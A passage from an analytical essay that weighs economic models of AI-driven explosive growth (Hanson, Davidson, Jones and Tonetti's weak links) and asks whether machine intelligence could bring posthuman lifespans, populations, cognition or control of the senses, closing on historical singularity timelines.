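A bigger omission is the cost of giving these workers bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each but leave them out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to reinvest more than 80% of its output. That assumption is too pessimistic, because many jobs don't need a body and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. But the result is much less certain for an economy that still needs a lot of physical work.

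### Hanson's tenfold acceleration

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, got a similar acceleration from falling computer prices. In simplified notation, his growth rate is

(a + h × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m).

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, which halves them every two years). The letters h, m and k are the weights of human labour, computers and other capital in production.

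For the period before machines can replace people, Hanson sets h at 0.25, m at 0.02 and k at 0.5, and the formula gives growth of 4.3% a year. When machines take over all the work, the weight of human labour moves to computers, so h falls to zero, m rises to 0.27 and growth rises to 45% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu quote this figure as 40%, but Hanson's numbers give 45%. These rates are continuously compounded, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

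Most of the jump comes from giving far more weight to the input that improves fastest. Hanson assumes in this version that faster growth doesn't speed up technological progress, so he regards the estimate as conservative. But it depends on computer prices continuing to fall very quickly. If they halved every two and a half years instead of every two, the formula would give 37%.

Hanson also considers what would happen if people kept some jobs, perhaps because customers valued being served by a human. If those jobs had a fifth of labour's original weight, the economy would double every 27 months. The human work would slow growth but not cap it, because Hanson assumes in his formula that one kind of work can replace another fairly easily. Much of the later dispute concerns that assumption.

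### Machines that also produce ideas

Davidson's version of the feedback loop also includes new ideas. In Kremer's cycle, a larger population produced more ideas, which in turn allowed the population to grow. That cycle broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. AI workers would restore it, because extra output could buy more of them and some of them would do research.

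Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition for growth to keep accelerating. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when everything that money can buy, now including workers, rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

r + d > 1,

where r is the returns to research for the economy as a whole. Using the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors, they put r at 0.32, so d must be above 0.68. In principle d should be about 1, since a country that copied every factory and everyone in it could make everything twice. Ideas can therefore get harder to find quite quickly without preventing an explosion, provided that machines can do nearly all the work.

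Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of over a third that it then causes such growth, and multiplied the two. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of explosive growth were about even. Progress since then is a reason to raise Davidson's estimate that the AI will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about how the AI would affect the economy.

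### The knife-edge objection

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such results follow trivially from fragile assumptions. In the simplest model of this kind, output is proportional to capital raised to some power. If the power is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually stop growth. If it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Only a power of exactly 1 gives steady growth, which is why economists call the condition a knife edge.

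Hanson's results can be very sensitive to the weight of human labour. In one of his variations, where technology improves with production experience, he can choose parameters that give the familiar doubling time of 16 years. If the weight of human labour then falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and the economy accelerates without limit. A forecast that depends on the third decimal place of this weight is unreliable, because economists can barely measure it.

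Davidson argues that the objection applies more to steady growth than to acceleration. Economists have struggled to build a model that explains technological progress and also yields steady exponential growth, and most attempts need some parameter to have exactly the right value. In the model he finds most plausible, steady growth comes from a population that grows at a steady rate, but the UN expects population growth to slow. Acceleration only requires r + d to be above 1, which is true for a wide range of values.

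That seems a good answer to the objection that acceleration needs a coincidence. It gives weaker support to any particular growth rate, because small changes in the parameters still have large effects on speed. The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that r would stay at 0.32 if AI researchers became almost unlimited, and expects it to trend towards zero without a major breakthrough. This is hard to rule out, because the estimate comes from an economy where people did the research.

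According to the same critique, runaway growth in one industry need not spread to others. A pizzeria might invest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with making those. This is a fair point about a machine that makes pizza, but it has less force against AI workers that could learn to make either food.

Output can't become infinite. Physical limits would end explosive growth, but they might not take effect soon enough to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that there is enough land and energy for the economy to grow about a hundredfold, even if people never learned to use either more efficiently. At 30% a year, that much growth would take about 18 years.

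### Weak links

The strongest economic case against a rapid acceleration comes from Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research also underlies much of the work on intelligence explosions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that growth may well accelerate. But he expects most of the gains to be delayed by "weak links", essential tasks that limit total output while they stay slow or costly. A modern desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is far from 100 million times as productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to compute.

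Economists describe the strength of weak links with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers substitute one thing for another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, making a task cheaper reduces its share of total spending, because people don't increase their use of it enough to offset the lower price. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that this has happened to computers. The share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere.

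The effect on output is easiest to see when the elasticity is 0.5. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI takes over, Z the output of all other tasks, and a and b constants for how important each group is. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/X + b/Z.

The share of income that goes to the AI tasks, s, equals a/X divided by 1/Y. If AI makes X unlimited, a/X falls to zero and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its original value, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Similarly, if a flight takes up a third of the time of a door-to-door trip, making the flight instant would make the whole trip only one and a half times as fast.

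For any elasticity σ below 1, the multiplier is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Income share of the tasks made unlimited | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| 33% (about half of all pay) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

On these figures, unlimited free software would make the economy at most about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft uses an elasticity of 0.3 and assumes that cognitive work is a third of the economy, so unlimited cognitive work would make the economy a little under a fifth richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a gain of 19% from replacing half of all inputs, which matches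 the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

Most of the gain from automation comes at the end. With an elasticity of 0.5, making the first 1% of the economy unlimited adds about 1% to output, but going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that a steady pace of automation could produce slow growth for a long time and then very fast growth as the last bottlenecks disappeared. Several decades of slow growth therefore wouldn't prove that AI's effect would stay small.

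The table understates the gains because it assumes that nobody changes jobs, when bookkeepers replaced by machines can do other work. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. If machines take over 90% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold, because ten times as many workers and ten times as much equipment are used for the remaining tasks. In the example of cognitive work with an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would rise from about 19% to nearly 80%. Real workers can't all retrain as nurses or electricians, so the actual gain is presumably between the two estimates.

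How quickly the gains arrive matters as much as their size. A tenfold rise in output would add about 26% a year to growth if spread over ten years, but less than 5% if spread over fifty.

The right elasticity is hard to know. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that gives an average of 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour, and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits for substitution between tasks, since firms also respond to prices by automating more. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a review that gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87. The bottom row of the table shows that the choice of elasticity greatly changes the result.

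### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much past growth came from automation. They divide productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people.

The baseline covers workers getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The baseline was about −0.1%, capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Nearly all the growth therefore came from machines getting better.

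In this accounting, automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches to a machine just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the weak links would soon have limited the gains.

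The accounting requires an estimate of how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, and no agency collects that data. Jones and Tonetti produced one by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The two economists call this measurement "heroic", which seems fair. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding largely disappears.

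### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation, and they simulate two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, the March draft projects that growth will rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and that incomes in 2060 will be just 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060.

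The fast case begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, because it treats the whole economy as if it already improved like the computer industry. Long-run growth also depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the slow case, nobody could tell for the next 75 years whether growth would eventually fall to that rate or explode.

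This model's long-run forecast is also very sensitive to one number, the strength of its feedback. Growth eventually explodes if the strength is above 1, and the model uses 0.95 in the slow case and about 2 in the fast one. At 0.95, growth would settle at 19% a year in the very distant future, but at 0.90 it would settle at 9%. The slow forecast for this century is less sensitive, but the model gives little reason for confidence about where the economy ends up.

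The results have also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a February talk, puts the share of past growth due to automation at around half. In the February abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), machines improve at least five percentage points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined. In the March abstract, the gap is at least three points, and the comparison is with people alone. In the newest simulations, from slides Jones presented on 1 May 2026, growth still takes decades to reach 3% in the slow case, but in the fast case it is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

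A July reply to the paper, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites the same 13% but an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower elasticity should make weak links more of a constraint, so other inputs must have changed too. Jones and Tonetti warned readers of the March draft that its numbers might change. Since then, the fast case has moved by several percentage points in about a month, though the slow case is still slow.

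### Would people remain the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree mostly because economists treat production bottlenecks as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links can limit growth but denies that human labour will be one for much longer. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. If robots can do most physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, the historical pace of automation is a poor guide to its future pace. On that assumption, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

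Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for at least several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. That last condition matters because an economy could expand its factories and power plants very quickly even if people still cared for patients with dementia, although statistics of total output would also reflect the slow sectors.

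The slow pace of physical automation gives some reason to doubt the 2030 date. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a famous robot race in 2005. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of their job.

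AI workers that could learn any job would differ from the machines in Jones and Tonetti's history, which took over one task at a time. Davidson counts such AI as labour, adding the number of AI workers to the number of human workers. Building more machines that could do electricians' work would then end a shortage of electricians. Jones and Tonetti also allow machines to replace people completely within a task, but in their account some tasks take much longer than others to reach that point. The disagreement is therefore about how uneven machine abilities will be, as it was in Hanson's landscape of tasks.

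Researchers could also aim their work at the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Real companies would have a strong reason to concentrate on whatever was holding up production, and Davidson suggests they might also reorganise their work to avoid tasks that machines couldn't do. This would probably make the acceleration faster than in the slow case. In a 2026 simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. That result depends on fast automation, which Jones doubts.

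### AI as normal technology

A machine that can do a job doesn't replace anyone until an employer uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy at roughly the pace of electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories, for instance, gained relatively little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around electric power, which took decades. A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be important, since they count electricity as normal.

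Jones describes a similar "business as usual" scenario, in which inventions such as electricity and the internet only kept growth in American income per person from falling below its steady 2% a year, and AI does the same for a few more decades. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

The comparison is a good guide to AI that people use as a tool. It is less convincing for AI that could manage its own adoption, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a firm's old systems. New firms could also start with AI workers and compete with firms that were slow to change. But an AI lawyer can't give itself the right to appear in court, and a government that wanted to protect jobs could refuse to grant that right.

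It is less clear that governments could do so for long. Erdil and Besiroglu note that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Slow adoption and regulation seem more likely to spread an acceleration over decades than to prevent it, though spreading it out might keep growth below 30%.

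### Signs in the economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for early signs of such an acceleration. If machines were starting to replace labour on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be receiving a larger share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of the economy's capital. He found that most of the signs he looked for were missing.

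More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, a clear move toward meeting Nordhaus's test. But the share going to computers has fallen, and income per person still follows its old 2% trend. A rising capital share can also have other causes, such as weaker competition between firms.

Davidson accepted in 2021 that the missing signs were a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about two decades. Beyond that, he thought it hard to draw conclusions. The weak-links argument supports him, because it implies that growth would hardly change until machines had taken over most tasks. The tests could therefore give little warning, particularly if AI spread through many kinds of work at about the same time. Capital's share of income might rise before growth does, which would make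 it a more useful sign to watch.

### What forecasters expect

Economists have usually given explosive growth very little chance. In a survey of growth experts that Davidson reviews, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the organisers told them only about growth in the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most jobs.

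Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Evidence of rapid AI progress might therefore do little to narrow the gap between their forecasts.

Because of weak links, someone could expect very capable AI and still forecast modest growth. Suppose AI made all cognitive work unlimited over ten years, and this added the 19% in the table. Growth would rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year, from 2% to a little under 4%. A forecaster who predicts this may accept nearly everything AI researchers predict about software and still doubt that robots or displaced office workers could quickly relieve the shortages elsewhere.

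With more generous assumptions, growth of well over 4% is possible even without robots. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, using an elasticity of 0.5 and leaving out advances in robotics. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the middle one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use imply a scenario close to the middle one.

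The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Faster research adds almost nothing to growth in any of them, because physical tasks still hold it back and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Nearly all the extra growth comes from replacing cognitive work within a few years, so a growth rate of 15% would last only if machines went on to do much of the physical work too.

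## From faster progress to a changed human condition

Premise 5 is that the result would pass at least one posthuman threshold. Economic growth alone doesn't make that likely. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts output per person at about $75,000 a year in the United States and $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Americans are almost 40 times as rich but live only about 17 years longer, roughly 79 years compared with 62. Another 40-fold rise in income is therefore very unlikely to add 400 years. To bring about a posthuman condition, machine intelligence would probably have to supply things that no amount of money can buy today.

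### A century of progress in ten years

The usual argument is that machine intelligence would speed up science enough to invent those things. Amodei, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

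He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same people often make several of them and some were possible long before anyone made them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of famous cases, and most discoveries look overdue in hindsight.

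In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology in general, using a growth model that allows for diminishing returns to research. In this model, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, or nearly ten-million-fold in ten years. In the model, that growth produces more than three centuries of progress.

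They accept that research also requires equipment and experiments, which often have to be run one after another, so they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of about a thousand. However, the calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up for slow experiments. If a step in the research has to take five years, even a million times as many researchers won't shorten it.

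MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put enormous effort into designing the rest well. They add that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced quickly enough. This is a reasonable defence of their claim, but it weakens the link to premise 5, because three centuries of progress in mathematics wouldn't make anyone live longer. The thresholds therefore need separate arguments.

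### What a 500-year life expectancy requires

If the yearly risk of death is m at every age, then

life expectancy = 1/m.

A life expectancy of 500 years requires average yearly mortality of about 0.2%, roughly the risk for a 40-year-old in a rich country. Bostrom notes that someone who kept the mortality of a 20-year-old would live for about 1,000 years on average. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses newer figures of 0.05% to 0.08% a year and gives an average of about 1,400 years. Most deaths among people that young have external causes, such as accidents, so medicine could raise life expectancy past 500 years even if roads became no safer.

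An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years to life. Reaching 500 this way would take more than fifty halvings. Even a cure for every common cancer would leave people far short, so the criterion practically requires a treatment that stops or repeatedly reverses ageing.

Amodei expects accelerated biology to double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. The comparison is weak, because much of that rise came from preventing childhood deaths, and that gain can't be repeated. He admits that slowing ageing would need different methods, and offers better evidence that it may be possible: some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years.

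A lifespan of 150 years is less than a third of Bostrom's threshold for a posthuman condition. Amodei's forecast for the decade after powerful AI arrives is very ambitious, but it does not meet Bostrom's definition on lifespan. Amodei suggests that living to 150 might nevertheless give people time to benefit from further advances, each arriving soon enough to keep them alive for the next. He calls this "escape velocity" and adds that biology may not allow it.

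The treatment would not have to reach everyone. If a third of humanity could expect to live 1,400 years and the rest about 73, average life expectancy worldwide would be slightly over 500 years. The world would then count as posthuman even though most people lived no longer than they do now.

### AI's record in medicine

By late 2026, AI had helped produce promising drugs but had not yet changed life expectancy. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In its two main late-stage trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the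 date for the FDA's decision.

How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is debatable. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even a successful drug will have taken about seven years to get from discovery to a decision.

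Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a clearer case. Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. A larger trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for a year. Its main results are due in October 2029.

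Rentosertib may also affect ageing. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, reports that six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate biological age from blood proteins, gave younger readings for patients who took the drug. But Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, cautions that slower ageing is hard to distinguish from successful treatment of the lung disease. A patient whose lungs improve may well have healthier blood without ageing more slowly.

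Researchers have also begun to test rejuvenation more directly. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reports the first treatment of a participant in a clinical trial of cellular reprogramming, which aims to make old cells behave like young ones. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an ophthalmologist injecting ER-100, an experimental treatment, into one eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. Restoring his optic nerve would be a major achievement, but it would not stop the rest of his body from ageing.

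The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, finds that they tend to do better than other drugs in the first phase of human trials, but that this advantage may not last. One prominent candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, never got beyond an early trial.

### Slow trials and the reply to them

At the FDA pass rates cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 of every 100 ordinary drugs that enter human trials pass the first phase, 23 pass the second, and six or seven pass the third. Choosing better drugs to test could greatly improve these odds. If all 100 passed, companies would get about fifteen times as many drugs from the same number of first-phase trials. But a third-phase trial can last one to four years, and a drug that patients have to take for a year takes a year to test, however well it is designed.

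Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A cancer drug that extends life by a few months needs a huge study to show its benefit, but regulators can move quickly when the effect is large, as they did when they approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If an effective drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several attempts within his 5 to 10 years, instead of the one they could make at the pace of zasocitinib.

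His reply is stronger for ageing than it first appears, because testing a treatment meant to extend life to 500 years doesn't require waiting 500 years. Among 10,000 people aged 70, about 200 would normally die within a year. If a treatment reduced their risk to 0.2%, only about 20 would, a difference large enough to see without subtle statistics. A treatment that only slowed ageing in younger people would be much harder to test, because few of them would die during the trial whether or not it worked. For this reason Amodei thinks the most important requirement is a reliable measure of ageing, one that a drug can't improve without also improving health. The problems with rentosertib's ageing clocks suggest that no such measure exists yet.

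Even a dramatic one-year result would leave doubts about side effects that take decades to appear, so regulators might reasonably take longer to approve such a treatment for healthy 30-year-olds than for people likely to die soon. Amodei also expects some people to refuse treatments that work. These obstacles make his ten-year timeline doubtful, but they are much weaker reasons to think medicine could never reach the threshold, and premise 5 has no deadline.

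### A trillion persons

A trillion people is 125 times the present population of about eight billion, or nearly seven doublings. Reaching it would take about 485 years at 1% annual growth, or about 230 years at 2.1%, the peak rate of 1968. Population growth is now slowing.

Longer lives would help less than one might expect. If the number of births each year stays constant, the population eventually settles at

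births per year × life expectancy.

At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, lives of 500 years would give a population of 65 billion, and even lives of 1,400 years would give only 182 billion. For the population to grow much larger, people would also have to have many more children, and so far they have tended to have fewer as they got richer.

Digital minds could multiply as fast as the hardware to run them. Li and Bye estimated that the chips planned up to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion AI agents on a cheap model. Reaching a trillion, about 530 times as many, would take about four years if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, and about seven years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Power shortages or larger models could easily make these estimates wrong, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the wait to approach five centuries.

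Whether the world would then contain a trillion persons depends on what it takes to have a mind, which philosophers dispute. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. On their view, a sufficiently faithful upload has a mind for the same reason that the original person did. Their view leaves open whether an AI agent has one, because its organisation is quite different from a brain's. Others think that minds depend on the biology of living brains. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. If he was right, neither uploads nor AI agents would be persons.

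A third position puts less weight on consciousness. Many philosophers have tied personhood to abilities such as planning, understanding reasons and thinking of oneself as lasting through time. A capable AI agent might have enough of these abilities to qualify as a person, even if nobody could tell whether it felt anything. But using this standard to count a population seems dangerous, because a company could add a million persons by starting a million sessions of the same program. The law already treats companies as persons for some purposes, and population figures don't include them.

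Bostrom's claim that uploading would "almost certainly" produce a posthuman condition is plausible if functionalism is true. An upload would begin with a human being's memories and personality, so it has a much better claim to be a person than an AI agent does. But Amodei thinks uploading probably won't happen within the 5 to 10 years he discusses, even with powerful AI to help. The machines that could soon number a trillion are therefore AI agents, whose claim to be persons is weaker.

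Bostrom adds that uploads could meet the lifespan criterion, since they wouldn't age and could keep backup copies. Whether they did would depend on how their owners used them. If a firm made a thousand copies of an engineer for an afternoon's work and then deleted them, it would have created a thousand people with a life expectancy of a few hours. Widespread copying of this kind could push the population past a trillion while reducing average life expectancy.

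### Cleverer machines and cleverer people

Superintelligent machines would exceed the cognitive threshold by definition, but the criterion requires a large fraction of the population to exceed it. If the machines are persons and there are enough of them, they meet the criterion themselves. Otherwise, humans have to become much cleverer. If IQs follow a bell curve, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. The threshold is 30 points above that, so an average person would have to gain 125 points. IQ tests can't measure anything so far from normal, so this is only a rough indication of the gap.

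Constant access to a superintelligent adviser would close the gap only if the adviser counted as part of the person's own "cognitive capacities". Chalmers and another philosopher, Andy Clark, argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it in the right way. By the same reasoning, an AI system that someone consulted about everything could be part of that person's mind. But a chess player who repeats a computer's moves wins more games without becoming better at chess. Counting the adviser as part of the person similarly stretches the meaning of "cognitive capacities" a lot, because the adviser would do just as well without the person.

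Changing human brains is a separate problem from building intelligent machines. Amodei expects faster neuroscience to expand people's cognitive and emotional abilities, but he is much more specific about curing mental illness than about making healthy people more intelligent. Genetic enhancement before birth would spread slowly. Even if every newborn had it, enhanced people would take about 30 years to make up nearly half of the population. Machine intelligence might help to design safe implants or drugs for adults, but its own abilities are not evidence that human brains can be changed greatly.

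### Control of the senses and the end of suffering

Near-complete control over sensory input needs both convincing artificial experiences and a way to deliver them. Machine intelligence could supply the experiences fairly directly, by creating detailed surroundings for each user and changing them on request. Delivering touch, taste, balance and pain is harder, and would probably require a device connected to the nervous system. Billions of healthy people would have to accept the device, and regulators would presumably want strong evidence before allowing nonessential surgery. Uploads would avoid the problem, because all their sensory input would already be data.

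Human preference is a serious obstacle if the criterion requires most people to spend most of their time in artificial surroundings, because many would rather go for a real walk. Bostrom points out that people may not use a capability once they have it. But someone who could switch off pain or change the view at will, and rarely did, would arguably still have control. If having control is enough, people would need to want the device but not a virtual life, which seems much more likely.

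Suffering is harder still, because much of it has nothing to do with illness. Amodei thinks accelerated neuroscience could probably cure most depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress, which would help hundreds of millions of people. But mentally healthy people still grieve, feel lonely and get their hearts broken. People also harm one another, and Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy in the way he thinks it will favour health.

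A more radical method would be to change how the brain responds to misfortune. Bostrom mentions the possibility of safely controlling the circuitry responsible for well-being. If this worked, suffering could become rare even if misfortune remained common. Many people would refuse it, though, because a parent who felt nothing after a child's death would seem to have lost something important. Even if only a fairly small minority refused, suffering could remain common. This criterion therefore depends more on human choices than the others do, and extra intelligence may not change those choices.

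### Which thresholds are closest

If AI systems can be persons, machine intelligence would most directly meet the population and cognition criteria. Superintelligent systems would already have the required cognitive abilities, and making a trillion of them would take hardware and electricity but no new kind of invention. Uploading could also provide sensory control and long lives, but it would require another very difficult invention.

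If machines can't be persons, the shortest route to a posthuman condition is probably the sixth criterion, which covers any change as profound as the others. People would no longer be the most capable minds on Earth, and might no longer need to work or make the most important decisions. Some readers will consider this obviously posthuman, but Amodei gives a reason for doubt. He imagines that hunter-gatherers might have thought modern life had no purpose without hunting, yet their descendants found other things to care about. People might adjust similarly to losing economic importance, particularly if they still fell in love, raised children and died at ninety. Losing control over their own future seems more profound, but machine intelligence would not necessarily cause it.

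The remaining criteria require changes to human bodies or brains. A longer lifespan is the most likely of these changes to follow, because people already spend heavily on staying alive and medicine has established ways of testing and distributing treatments. But it depends on a treatment for ageing that nobody has found. Premise 5 is therefore plausible over a long period, but anyone who doubts that machines can be persons should expect a delay, possibly a long one, between an economic explosion and a posthuman condition.

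## How soon and how fast: the timescales proposed

Premise 5 has no deadline, but most public argument about machine intelligence concerns dates. It tends to conflate when human-level machines will arrive, how long the transition would take after that, and whether it will happen at all, even given thousands of years. Bostrom treats the claim that the transition would be sudden as logically distinct from the claim that it would be early. If engineers ran the first upload in 2300 and the economy then doubled every month, the transition would be sudden but late. If AI systems could do nearly all intellectual work by 2028, but firms, courts and hospitals took sixty years to make full use of them, it would be early but slow.

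The case against a plateau holds even if the transition is slow and starts late. Bostrom asks people who doubt that the relevant technologies will arrive whether they think them infeasible or only far off: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" Small chances add up over such periods. If the chance of building human-level machines were 0.1% in any year, it would be 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. This calculation assumes the yearly chance never falls towards zero, which someone who expects a plateau would dispute.

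### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled discussing with John von Neumann how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but he gave no date for it. Good thought in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a singularity around 2045.

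Kurzweil got his date by extending trends. He plotted the performance of computing, communications and biotechnology over time and found that each grew exponentially, typically doubling every couple of years. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns. His singularity is more gradual than Vinge's, because it comes from steadily faster progress across technology and doesn't need a machine that suddenly improves itself out of control.

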